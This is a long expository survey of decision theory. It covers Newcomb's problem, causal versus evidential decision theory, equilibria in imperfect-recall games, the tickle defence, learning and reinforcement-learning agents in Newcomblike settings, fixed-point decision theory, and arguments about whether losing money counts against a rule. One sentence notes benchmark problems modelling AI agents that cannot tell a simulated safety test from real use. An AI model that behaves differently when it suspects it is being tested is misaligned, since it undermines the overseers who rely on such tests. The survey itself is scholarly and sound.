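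The vote also has a spurious equilibrium at p = 0, where all the choosers are certain of taking both boxes. The formula then gives a loss of $250 for taking one box, because a lone copy that did so would be outvoted two to one. The choosers therefore have no causal reason to change, and the original leaves with $1,000.

### Where the slope gives no reason to move

Spurious equilibria of this kind follow from a theorem that Tewolde and colleagues (2023) proved. The causal equilibria of a game are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the policy's expected value. These are points at which the slope of a function gives no reason to take a small step in any permitted direction. For a single probability x, there are three ways to satisfy the condition:

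- x is between 0 and 1 and the slope is zero.
- x is 0 and the slope is zero or negative, so only an impossible negative probability could do better.
- x is 1 and the slope is zero or positive.

In the two-simulation example, the slope is 2x × M − K. It is negative at x = 0, zero at x = 0.0005 and positive at x = 1, which gives the three equilibria in the table.

Comparing a small change of policy with a change by a single instance makes the theorem less surprising. Raising x slightly makes every instance a little more likely to take one box. The chance that two instances both change their acts as a result is roughly the square of the tiny chance that one does, so it hardly matters. The effect of the policy change is therefore almost entirely the sum of the effects of lone changes, which CDT combined with thirding measures. In the example, a lone instance's advantage from one-boxing is exactly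 a third of the slope, because there are three instances.

The best policy has to be one of these points, since otherwise a small change would improve it. It is therefore always a causal equilibrium, as Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown in 1997. But a causal equilibrium is not always the best policy, because you can't tell from the slope alone whether a point is the highest peak, a lower one, or even the bottom of a valley.

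The evidential test is stricter, and every policy that passes it also passes the causal test. If the player has only one decision point, only the best policies pass the evidential test. With several decision points, bad policies can pass too. Suppose the two copies in the earlier example wake up in rooms of different colours, so that they face different decision points. If both plan to take both boxes, changing what is done in just one room won't get the box filled, so the plan passes the evidential test too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example and notes that such coordination failures can cause arbitrarily large losses. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that the same policies pass both tests whenever the player never meets the same decision point twice in one play of the game.

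Many evidential theorists would not hold the choice in the other room fixed. Someone who takes one box in a red room has good evidence that their copy in a blue room is doing the same, and Jeffrey's formula would include that evidence. The evidential equilibrium of game theory is narrower than EDT because it counts only the correlation between instances that cannot tell their situations apart.

### Finding the best policy

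Best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz favours, would reject all these spurious equilibria by choosing the equilibrium with the highest value. In a game of imperfect recall, this means finding the best policy. A policy's value is a polynomial in its probabilities, like x² × M + (1 − x) × K, and Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that any polynomial of such probabilities is the value function of some game. Maximising these polynomials is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, so finding the best policy is NP-hard too. Even deciding whether a game has a causal equilibrium worth at least a given amount is NP-hard.

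Finding any one causal equilibrium is easier, because a computer can start from some policy and follow the slope uphill. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show that the time needed to find a rough answer grows only polynomially with the size of the game. When very high precision is required, the problem is complete for a class called continuous local search, which computer scientists believe is easier than the class that contains the problem of finding evidential equilibria. They end by asking whether causal reasoning might suit agents with limited computing power. It might, but a causal equilibrium is easier to find because a policy can qualify as one even if it is far from the best.

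*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 problems, some of which model AI agents that cannot tell a simulated safety test from real use. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. Methods that look only for causal equilibria could handle much larger ones. The fastest was regret matching, which favours acts that would have done better in earlier rounds. It was often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient methods, and the equilibria it found were at least as good and sometimes better.

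### Predictors that run no simulation

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can reach the best policy in other Newcomb problems if the chooser has suitable self-locating beliefs. They define the best policy as the one with the highest expected value given that the chooser adopts it, which is an evidential standard. They describe the predictor, or anyone else whose behaviour is linked to the chooser's, by a function that gives the probability of each act they might perform under each policy the chooser might have.

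The simplest case is a function that simulations could reproduce exactly. For this, the predictor must be able to get the same results by sampling a fixed number of acts from the chooser's policy and responding to the sample. The chooser can then reason as if the predictor worked that way, and the best policy will be among those that CDT allows.

In the main example, Dorothea is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who has to decide twice and forgets the first occasion before the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora does. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

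F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is what would happen if Theodora simulated her sister three times on each occasion and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Altogether that makes six simulations and one original, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. Her policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and three policies pass the causal test:

| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Value of the policy |
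|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest possible |
| About 0.88 | 2.19, the highest possible |

With the self-locating beliefs, CDT permits the best policy, but it also permits both always defecting and the worst policy. To recommend only the best policy, CDT would again need a separate way to choose between equilibria.

Many functions do not correspond exactly to any simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that the function only needs to be smooth, with a definite slope everywhere. The chooser's credence in being the predictor then depends on how strongly the predictor responds to small changes in the policy. Under these beliefs, CDT allows exactly the policies that no small change would improve to first order, and the best policy is always one of them.

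The method fails for some predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for at least one problem with such a predictor, no reasonable self-locating beliefs would make CDT allow the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if choosers give some credence to being any exact copy of themselves that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise. This limitation may not be serious if Arntzenius is right that nothing physical responds so abruptly to a person's state of mind.

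A causal theorist has more reason to object to the beliefs themselves. Neal's sorting predictor consults a table of groups, and nothing in it deliberates about boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that choosers might identify with the prediction anyway, if what choosers are depends only on how they behave, and acknowledge looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. But their framework leaves open why the chooser's policy and the other party's behaviour are linked. It would apply equally to the smoking case if the smoker took their policy as evidence about their genes. A smoker who gave some credence to being their own gene would quit to avoid cancer, which is the choice CDT was meant to reject. The argument is much more convincing when the predictor runs a copy of the chooser.

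### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the chooser knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but a chooser who might be a copy doesn't know this. A causal theorist can therefore say that such a chooser faces a different problem, in which the choice may affect the prize, and that taking both boxes is still right in Newcomb's problem.

Neal accepts that one could read the rules this way, but concludes that there would then be no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor. On the other reading, such a problem exists, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when r is close to 1, but that intuition doesn't favour EDT over CDT on either reading. CDT and EDT can differ only when the predictor is less accurate, and Neal favours two-boxing in those cases.

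This depends on simulation being the only way to reach such accuracy. Neal (2006) challenges anyone who disagrees to suggest another method that does not involve backward causation. One obvious candidate, predicting from people's known opinions, gives a high hit rate but not a high r. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing for thirty years is easy to predict without a brain scan, but the predictor would almost certainly be wrong about her if she took one box after all.

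Neal's argument for taking one box also depends on the simulation being conscious. If a computer could imitate someone's reasoning without having any experiences, choosers would know from their own experience that they were not the simulation. Neal would then treat the predictor like one that sorts people into groups, and take both boxes.

Nobody knows whether such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, because measuring a quantum state precisely enough to duplicate it would disturb it. A rougher copy might be enough if thought depends only on larger features of the brain. Neal suspects that a rougher copy would work for some people, but that others would quite often choose differently from their simulations. A program on a digital computer is easy to copy exactly, and a predictor could run the copy on a faster machine before the original chooses. Neal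 regards that as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious choosers or one.

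## What evidential reasoners and learning agents settle on

EDT's values depend on the predictor's accuracy, r, which stays fixed while the chooser deliberates, so EDT has so far seemed free of the loops that trouble CDT. But people learn about themselves as they deliberate, and what they learn can make their act weaker evidence about the forecast. An agent that has to learn r from experience has another difficulty because it gets evidence only about the acts it takes.

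### The tickle defence

In the smoking case, the tickle defence assumes that the gene affects smoking only through the urge, or "tickle". Someone who notices the urge might have a credence of 0.9 that they will get cancer, and smoking would not change that credence. If smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, as before, smoking has an evidential value of −8 and abstaining −9, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

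Newcomb's chooser feels no urge that reveals the forecast. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that a rational chooser always has a substitute, which is knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the reasoning. Rational people act on their beliefs and desires, so anything that makes a rational choice predictable must work through these. Let T be a full description of what the chooser believes and wants. For someone who knows T,

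P(million given one box and T) = P(million given both boxes and T)

The act then provides no further evidence, and EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. In his version of the argument, Jeffrey held that people act on the credences they have at the end of deliberation, which already reflect any evidence the act could provide. He didn't mention what causes the choice.

As in Bermúdez's argument, self-knowledge would have to remove nearly all of the correlation. At r = 0.9, the probability of the million is 0.8 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and that gap would have to fall to K/M, or 0.001.

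### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

Skyrms modelled deliberation under EDT and found that it could stop too early. In the model, the chooser's probability of one-boxing, t, moves towards whichever act has the higher evidential value. The $1 million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, but this gap shrinks to zero as the chooser becomes certain of either act. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × t × (1 − t), which is 0.8 for someone who is evenly divided. One-boxing looks much better to that person, so t rises and the gap shrinks. At t = 0.9997 the gap is about 0.001, and the two acts tie because a 0.001 difference in the chance of $1 million is worth the same as the extra $1,000 from two-boxing. If t rose any further, two-boxing would look better and t would fall back, so the chooser stays almost certain of one-boxing but never becomes certain. Only someone who started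 with t below about 0.0003 would become certain of two-boxing.

Eells replied that choosers also feel some urgency to decide, which would push them out of indecision. Huttegger objects that EDT represents only beliefs and desires, so adding urgency produces a different theory.

Huttegger's own model instead drops the assumption that the gap depends on how certain the chooser is. The gap shrinks because the chooser is learning about their own attitudes, and it keeps shrinking whatever their leaning. Suppose that each round of thought halves it:

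1. At the start the gap is 0.8. One-boxing is better by $799,000, so the leaning towards it rises.
2. After nine rounds the gap is 0.0016, and one-boxing is better by only about $560.
3. After ten rounds the gap is 0.0008. Two-boxing is now better by about $220, and the leaning towards one-boxing starts to fall.
4. As the gap approaches zero, the advantage of two-boxing approaches $1,000, and the chooser becomes certain of taking both boxes.

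Skyrms's chooser stops deliberating when one-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected utility. Huttegger sees no reason to stop there, because the act is still correlated with the forecast and more deliberation might reveal something. The tie is also easily broken, since any further weakening of the correlation makes two-boxing better.

In the simplest version of this model, the chooser becomes certain that they will take both boxes but has a credence of one half that the million is there. Huttegger treats this as a side effect of forcing the two conditional probabilities to add up to 1. If the probabilities can vary separately, the chooser may instead conclude that the box is empty whatever they do.

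### Where the agreement ends

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational people who know their own minds, but he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Someone who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are may still face a Newcomb problem. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare EDT and CDT at their best, and that CDT also requires more than ordinary people can manage.

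The predictor's knowledge is a more serious limit. Huttegger concedes that the gap may remain if the chooser thinks the predictor knows something about how they decide that deliberation can't uncover. Such a chooser lacks what Huttegger calls "integrity", because something besides their beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what they do. Neal's sorting predictor could easily put people in this position if it used traits that nobody can discover by thinking. The tickle defence therefore makes EDT agree with CDT only when the predictor relies almost entirely on things that choosers can find out about themselves.

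Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus and found that agreement there needs further assumptions. Let survival be worth 1, let travel cost 0.1, and let r = 0.9. CDT's only fixed point is then a leaning of about 44 percent towards fleeing. For EDT, let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the man stays in Damascus, and f the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that he flees there. Staying is worth s and fleeing is worth 0.9 − f, so they tie when

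s + f = 0.9

At the start, s is 0.1 and f is 0.9. Khan thinks the most plausible path moves both by the same amount towards their average, because there is no more reason to trust one than the other. On that path, both end at 0.5 and their sum is always 1, so staying is always better by 0.1 and the man becomes certain that he will stay.

In Newcomb's problem, the acts tie when the difference between the conditional probabilities reaches a certain value, and deliberation reduces that difference however those probabilities change. In Death in Damascus, the acts tie when the sum of the probabilities reaches a certain value, but the sum stays the same if they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. For deliberation to end at CDT's leaning, s and f would have to move by unequal amounts, and the leaning would have to change at exactly the right speed relative to them. Khan considers this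 contrived, and the idea of getting to know one's own mind doesn't explain why deliberation would run at that speed.

### Acts of probability zero

Certainty causes a different problem for EDT. The probability of a state S given an act A is P(S and A) divided by P(A), which is undefined if P(A) is zero. The evidential value of taking one box is therefore undefined for someone who is certain of taking both. Huttegger uses the values that an almost certain chooser would have. The laws of probability don't require this, however, and a chooser who may use any number can pick one that justifies never trying the act.

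In an online comment, Gary Drescher, who discusses Newcomb's problem in the book *Good and Real*, describes an agent choosing between A and B. B pays 5, and A pays 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true. G is true exactly when the agent's credence in G is below 0.1. A credence below 0.1 would make G true and one above 0.1 would make it false, so the agent settles on 0.1.

With that credence, A seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B, and also thinks that G is more than 50 percent likely given A. A is then worth less than 5, so EDT recommends B, and the agent was right to be certain of it. These credences don't contradict each other:

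P(G) = P(G given B) × 1 + P(G given A) × 0 = 0.1 × 1 + 0 = 0.1

The probability of G given A is multiplied by zero, so it can take any value. Since the agent's credence in G is not below 0.1, G is false, and A would have yielded 10. CDT would avoid this mistake because it uses the overall credence in G, which is 0.1, and values A at 9.

Experience may not correct such a belief. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between receiving $5 and receiving $10. It forms expectations with a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets credences in mathematical statements, including statements about the agent's own program, much as a betting market sets prices. Suppose a rich trader in this market bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, and the bet is void if the agent takes the $5. The agent therefore takes the $5, and the trader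 loses nothing. The same thing happens in the next round, and the agent may go on taking the $5 forever.

### Occasional random acts

The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking each act at random with some small probability. No act then has probability zero, and the trader who bet against the $10 starts to lose money. The agent learns to take the $10 in all but a small share of rounds. However, even one random act could be disastrous. *What Would I Do?* points out that an agent can explore less and less often, so that the share of acts that are random approaches zero.

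In Newcomb's problem, what an evidential learner learns from exploring depends on what the predictor can foresee. The table gives average winnings when the predictor is always right about whatever it can foresee.

| Agent's usual act | Predictor foresees | Average from one box | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | Random acts too | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Only the usual act | $0 | $1,000 |
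| One box | Random acts too | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One box | Only the usual act | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor foresees even the agent's random acts, the agent finds a million dollars whenever it happens to take one box, and it learns to do so regularly. If the predictor foresees only the agent's usual act, a habitual two-boxer finds an empty box each time it tries one-boxing, which seems to confirm that two-boxing is better. A habitual one-boxer gets $1,000 more whenever it happens to take both boxes, so it soon switches, and two-boxing is the only habit that lasts.

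A predictor can change this by foreseeing only a few of the random acts. Suppose it foresees a fraction d of them and otherwise forecasts the usual act. A habitual two-boxer who tries one box then finds the million with probability d, so one-boxing pays more on average when d is above K/M. The condition is the same for a habitual one-boxer. With the usual prizes, foreseeing two random acts in a thousand would be enough, though learning could be very slow. A habitual two-boxer who tried one box in 1 percent of rounds would find the million only about once in 50,000 rounds.

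*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents a case in which the predictor has the same credences as the agent. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to explore but not when, so the agent ends up nearly always making the choice that corresponds to two-boxing. A similar agent would learn to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally able opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent would do well when it defected at random, because the opponent couldn't foresee those defections, and as it defected more often, the opponent would come to expect it to defect.

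An agent can normally learn what its acts cause by choosing them at random, because the other factors that affect the result are unrelated to a random choice. This method fails when a predictor foresees the random choices, since the results look just as they would if taking one box put the million there. An agent that learned about causes only from its own random acts would therefore take one box even if it followed CDT.

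An agent that explores at random learns what happens when it acts unexpectedly, but in Newcomb's problem it needs to know what happens when the predictor expects its act. *Predictable Exploration* proposes that the agent explore in ways others can foresee, so that a predictor would fill the box before a trial of one-boxing. But if the agent can also foresee its own exploration, the acts it knows it won't take have probability zero again. Predictable exploration is also risky in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an opponent who foresaw the agent's cooperation could exploit it. The post suggests trying out whole policies instead, such as cooperating slightly more often than one expects the opponent to. An early stage of the agent's reasoning, which others can predict, would choose the policy, and a later stage would carry it out. It is hard to decide how early a stage the agent can trust.

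### Learners that put values on acts

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how standard learning programs behave when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. One of its examples is a self-driving car. If the car drove carefully on some days and aggressively on others, without other drivers knowing which, careful driving would probably do better. But once other drivers know that a type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer.

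In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 or 0 and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. In each case, the probability of the higher payment equals the learner's probability of one-boxing. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, but for any fixed policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. The predictor responds to the policy and can't foresee the particular act. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor predicted the act with a fixed accuracy, this would be an ordinary learning problem.

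The learners are "value-based", meaning they keep an estimate of the reward that follows each act and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. By the main theorem, such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that it keeps exploring and its estimates are accurate once its policy stops changing. If it settled on one-boxing, its occasional trials of two-boxing would yield about 15, compared with 10 for one-boxing. Its estimate for two-boxing would then become the higher one, and it would change its policy. It can therefore settle only on two-boxing, which yields half as much as settling on one-boxing would.

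The loss can be much greater. In another of their examples, both acts carry a penalty of 100 × (p − ½)², where p is the probability of taking the first act, and the first act also gives a reward of 1. The best policy is p = 0.505, with an expected total of about 0.5. But the first act is better by 1 at every p, so the learner can only settle on always taking it, which gives a total of −24.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes do equally well. Always taking the same act meets this condition, whichever act it is. Such a learner could therefore settle on one-boxing, but it could also settle on the worse act in almost any problem, as the agent that never tries the $10 does.

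Bell and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in policy have only small effects. There may be several. For example, a learner might play a coordination game against a copy of itself, earning 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a is ratifiable, and so is always choosing b. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, but it earns only 2/3 on average.

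### Learners that never settle

Even where a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities at random, with equal probability. An "epsilon-greedy" learner can't do this, because it always takes the act with the highest estimate except when exploring. It keeps changing which city it favours, and since Death responds to its current policy, it nearly always dies. Even if it visited the cities equally often overall, it would survive far less often than someone who chose at random each day, who would survive half the time.

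Softmax learners can mix acts because they choose each one with a probability that depends on its estimated value. The lower a setting called the temperature, the more strongly they favour the act with the higher estimate. Bell and colleagues tested these learners on a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10, dying in Aleppo 5 and dying in Damascus 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each cooling speed, the learners reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

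Slow cooling does not always make a learner settle. Bell and colleagues built a three-act "Repellor Problem" whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three acts equally often. They prove that a softmax learner will almost surely never settle in this problem, because the rewards push it away when it gets close to that policy. They found similar behaviour, but have no proof of it, in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the learner's own probabilities, when a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In five runs each, softmax and epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves. The epsilon-greedy learners also switched less and less often, so even the overall share of each move seemed not to settle.

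They also prove a condition for epsilon-greedy learners whose policies never settle, but who take each act a stable share of the time in the long run. Always taking any act with a lasting share must earn the same as always taking any other such act. The condition describes how evidence accumulates, and meeting it doesn't make the result good. In Death in Damascus, both cities meet it because a man who always goes to the same city always dies.

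These failures come from assigning values to acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assigned values directly to policies and came to choose the policy with the highest evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare a value of 10 for always one-boxing with 5 for always two-boxing.

### An agent that compares policies

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a way to handle uncertainty when an agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities to some of its hypotheses. The agent works out how well each policy would do under the least favourable of those hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best result.

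In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent picks a probability p of one-boxing from a list of candidates. A predictor with accuracy r reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability q, given by the earlier formula with the policy p in place of the leaning t. With these prizes, the threshold accuracy is again 0.55. All policies earn the same at the threshold, always one-boxing is best above it, and always two-boxing is best below it.

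The agent chose the best policy at each accuracy tested, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible reward. Aryal and colleagues did not run causal or evidential agents on the problem, but the payoffs determine what those agents would earn. The table assumes that the evidential agent treats its act as evidence of its policy.

| Accuracy | Infra-Bayesian agent | EDT | CDT |
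|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.6 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.8 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

If a value-based learner of the kind Bell and colleagues studied settled on a policy, it would earn the same as CDT, because two-boxing pays $1 more under any given policy.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box for the right reason, while EDT gets the causal structure wrong. Their experiment can't support this, because the agent and EDT earn the same at every level of predictor accuracy. It also doesn't test learning, because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent therefore had nothing to find out and no unknown hypotheses for its worst-case rule to guard against. Unlike value-based learners, it has a correct model of how the predictor responds to policies.

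### Choosing a belief that comes true

*On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that an agent's real decision is instead which self-fulfilling belief to adopt. For example, people who believe they can improve will work at it and get better, while people who doubt it won't try and so don't improve.

Abram Demski and others have developed a similar idea into fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT. The agent starts with a function, b, instead of a fixed set of credences. For any credences p, b(p) gives the credences that would be accurate if the agent held p. FixDT then imposes two requirements:

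- The agent's credences must confirm themselves, so that b(p) = p.
- Among the credences that do so, the agent must adopt those with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one set of credences is self-fulfilling. FixDT also needs no separate account of action. For example, if a robot's motor runs exactly when the robot expects it to, then expecting it to run and expecting it not to run are both self-fulfilling, and the robot controls the motor by choosing what to expect.

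If choosers in Newcomb's problem do whatever they expect to do, expecting to take one box and expecting to take both are each self-fulfilling. FixDT then recommends the option with the higher evidential value, which at r = 0.9 is taking one box. Best-equilibrium CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because one-boxing isn't ratifiable.

The main doubt about FixDT is whether an agent could learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose that a credence of 1 or 0 in some event would be correct if the agent adopted it, and that 1 would be much better for the agent. Suppose the agent also considers a false hypothesis, that the event's true probability is always half the agent's credence. Under this hypothesis, a credence of 1 would lead to a probability of only 0.5. An agent that gives the hypothesis enough weight will conclude that 1 isn't self-fulfilling and adopt 0. The event then doesn't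 happen, as expected under both the true and the false hypothesis, so the agent gets no evidence against the false one. Drescher's agent is in a similar trap, except that it never tries a particular act, rather than a particular credence. Exploration is also harder under FixDT, because the agent can't adopt a credence of 1 while it thinks that credence would be wrong once adopted.

Agents can probably learn stable fixed points. Suppose the motor runs more often than the robot expects when the robot's credence that it will run is above 0.5, and less often than expected when that credence is below 0.5. If the credence is 0.9, hypotheses that push it towards 1 will predict better and gain influence. A credence of 0.5 is also self-fulfilling, but unstable.

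A stable fixed point can be terrible. Demski imagines a news network whose reports of expected bank runs help cause them. The actual number is always about 5 percent higher than the forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and more banks fail. The network could deliberately forecast fewer runs, but those forecasts would no longer be its honest credences, and viewers might learn to correct for the bias.

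One reply is that an agent could infer where an unstable fixed point lies. If its credences drift outwards from every side of some region, there must be a fixed point inside, which it could try next. Demski doubts that the knowledge would last. A hypothesis that roughly locates a stable point keeps gaining influence, because events turn out even closer to that point than the agent expected, whereas a hypothesis about an unstable point has to be exactly right. Even then it gains nothing on average, so chance losses eventually erode its influence. Demski offers this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof that agents can't learn such points.

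## Whether losing money counts against a rule

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that settles on two-boxing earns half as much as one that always one-boxes. One-boxers have long treated gaps like this as evidence that CDT gives bad advice. David Lewis, a two-boxer, reported their taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" in 1981.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two people who face Newcomb's problem once a month. Each time, they believe it is the only time, and they forget it afterwards. Eva follows EDT and usually collects $1,000,000, while Casey follows CDT and usually collects $1,000. Wells prefers to state the argument against CDT as an inference to the best explanation: followers of EDT end up richer, and the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. The argument could instead start from the premise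 that people should maximise their expected return, as Eva does, but expected return in this sense is just evidential value, so that version assumes from the start that CDT is wrong.

### Unequal prospects

Causalists explain Eva's wealth differently. In a case that Wells calls Bluecomb, an observer has put the million in the opaque box if the chooser seemed to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes one box will usually be far richer than a green-eyed person who takes both. Yet the blue-eyed person leaves $1,000 behind every month, and the green-eyed person could not have done better. If Newcomb's predictor looks for some feature of the brain that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack, it favours people like Eva in the same way. On this view, Casey has poor prospects despite choosing well.

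One-boxers can point out that the cases differ: people know their own eye colour, so in Bluecomb taking one box is no evidence about the contents, and EDT recommends taking both. Ahmed also uses Frankfurt cases to object to the reply in a different way. These are stories from the free will debate in which someone acts of their own accord, although a hidden intervener would have prevented any other choice. Ahmed interprets them as Newcomb problems and argues that anyone who excuses Casey by appeal to opportunities must say that the people in these stories have certain opportunities too, which many readers of the stories would deny.

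Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the disagreement to a choice between two experiments. If the contents of the boxes are fixed and only the act varies, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies people's decision theories before the predictor examines them, one-boxers earn far more. Both results follow from the description of the problem, so we can't tell from the winnings alone which experiment matters.

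### A game with equal prospects

Wells designed a case, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which the prediction does not affect anyone's prospects. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The chooser gets the box whether or not they pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then forecasts whether the chooser will pay, and sets a light.

| | Forecast: pays $3,000 | Forecast: takes it free |
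|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On or off at random | On |
| Bill in the box | Off | On or off at random |

The chooser can look at the light before deciding, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without seeing it.

Anyone who hasn't seen the light should take the box free under both rules, for an average gain of $1,000. Seeing the light changes EDT's advice. Suppose that r = 0.99 and the light is on. If the chooser pays $3,000, the predictor probably foresaw it, and in that case a lit light means that the box holds the cheque. If the chooser takes the box free, the predictor probably foresaw that, and there is a one in three chance of the bill. On Wells's assumptions the evidential values come to roughly these figures:

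| Light | Pay $3,000 | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $2,900 | $2,680 |
| Off | −$3,680 | −$3,900 |

So EDT recommends paying $3,000 for the box whatever the light shows. Eva can foresee that she would do this and lose $2,000 on average, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid the light. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average overall. Casey looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both had the same chance of a cheque from the coin toss, so unequal prospects don't explain why Eva does worse.

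With these payoffs, EDT recommends paying for the box only when the predictor's accuracy, r, is above about 0.97. Below that, Eva would look at the light and take the box for free, just as Casey does. A smaller price lowers the threshold, to about 0.69 if the box costs $1,000.

Evidentialists might say that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to take the box free. Wells answers that Casey can't bind himself either, so this can't explain why only Eva loses. Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* gives a better reply, that Wells has not described a single decision problem that both people face. When they decide whether to look at the light, Eva expects that she would then pay for the box, and Casey expects that he would not. Ahmed derives four decision problems from the story, and followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.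 He also gives a different case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) doubts that one-boxers can consistently give this reply. Eva and Casey also have different expectations in Newcomb's problem, where she thinks the opaque box is full and he thinks it is empty. If such differences make it unfair to compare winnings, one-boxers can't use Casey's poverty against CDT.

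### Buying an empty box

Two-boxers can say that they never had a chance of the million. They have no such excuse in Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer devised to make followers of CDT pay for something they could decline. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75.

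Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's credences that she predicted box 1, box 2 or no purchase. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so the credence that it is full is p0 + p2. For box 2 it is p0 + p1. Since p0 + p1 + p2 = 1, these two credences add up to 1 + p0, and at least one of them must be one half or more. The causal value of buying that box is therefore at least

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

CDT recommends a purchase whatever the buyer's credences are. But a buyer who takes a box, whichever it is, finds $3 in it only when the seller was wrong, so the average result is

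0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT recommends buying nothing. A follower of CDT will agree with EDT only after buying a box, because someone who has just bought one should think it has a 0.75 probability of being empty and is worth less than the dollar it cost.

With a $3 prize, buyers lose on average only if r is above two-thirds. But a seller who is right just over half the time can still profit by offering a smaller prize. The prize must be more than $2, so that CDT recommends buying, and less than $1/(1 − r), so that the seller gains on average. At r = 0.6, any prize between $2 and $2.50 works.

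### A sure loss over two days

The buyer in Adversarial Offer loses money only on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to make the loss guaranteed. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer would lose nothing by refusing both offers.

A follower of CDT who thinks ahead on Monday knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He cannot yet choose between the boxes, so he estimates the result of the purchase from the seller's record, as an observer would. He expects to lose $0.25 by buying, and canceling costs only $0.20, so he pays to cancel. The loss comes from his using CDT on Tuesday, since someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

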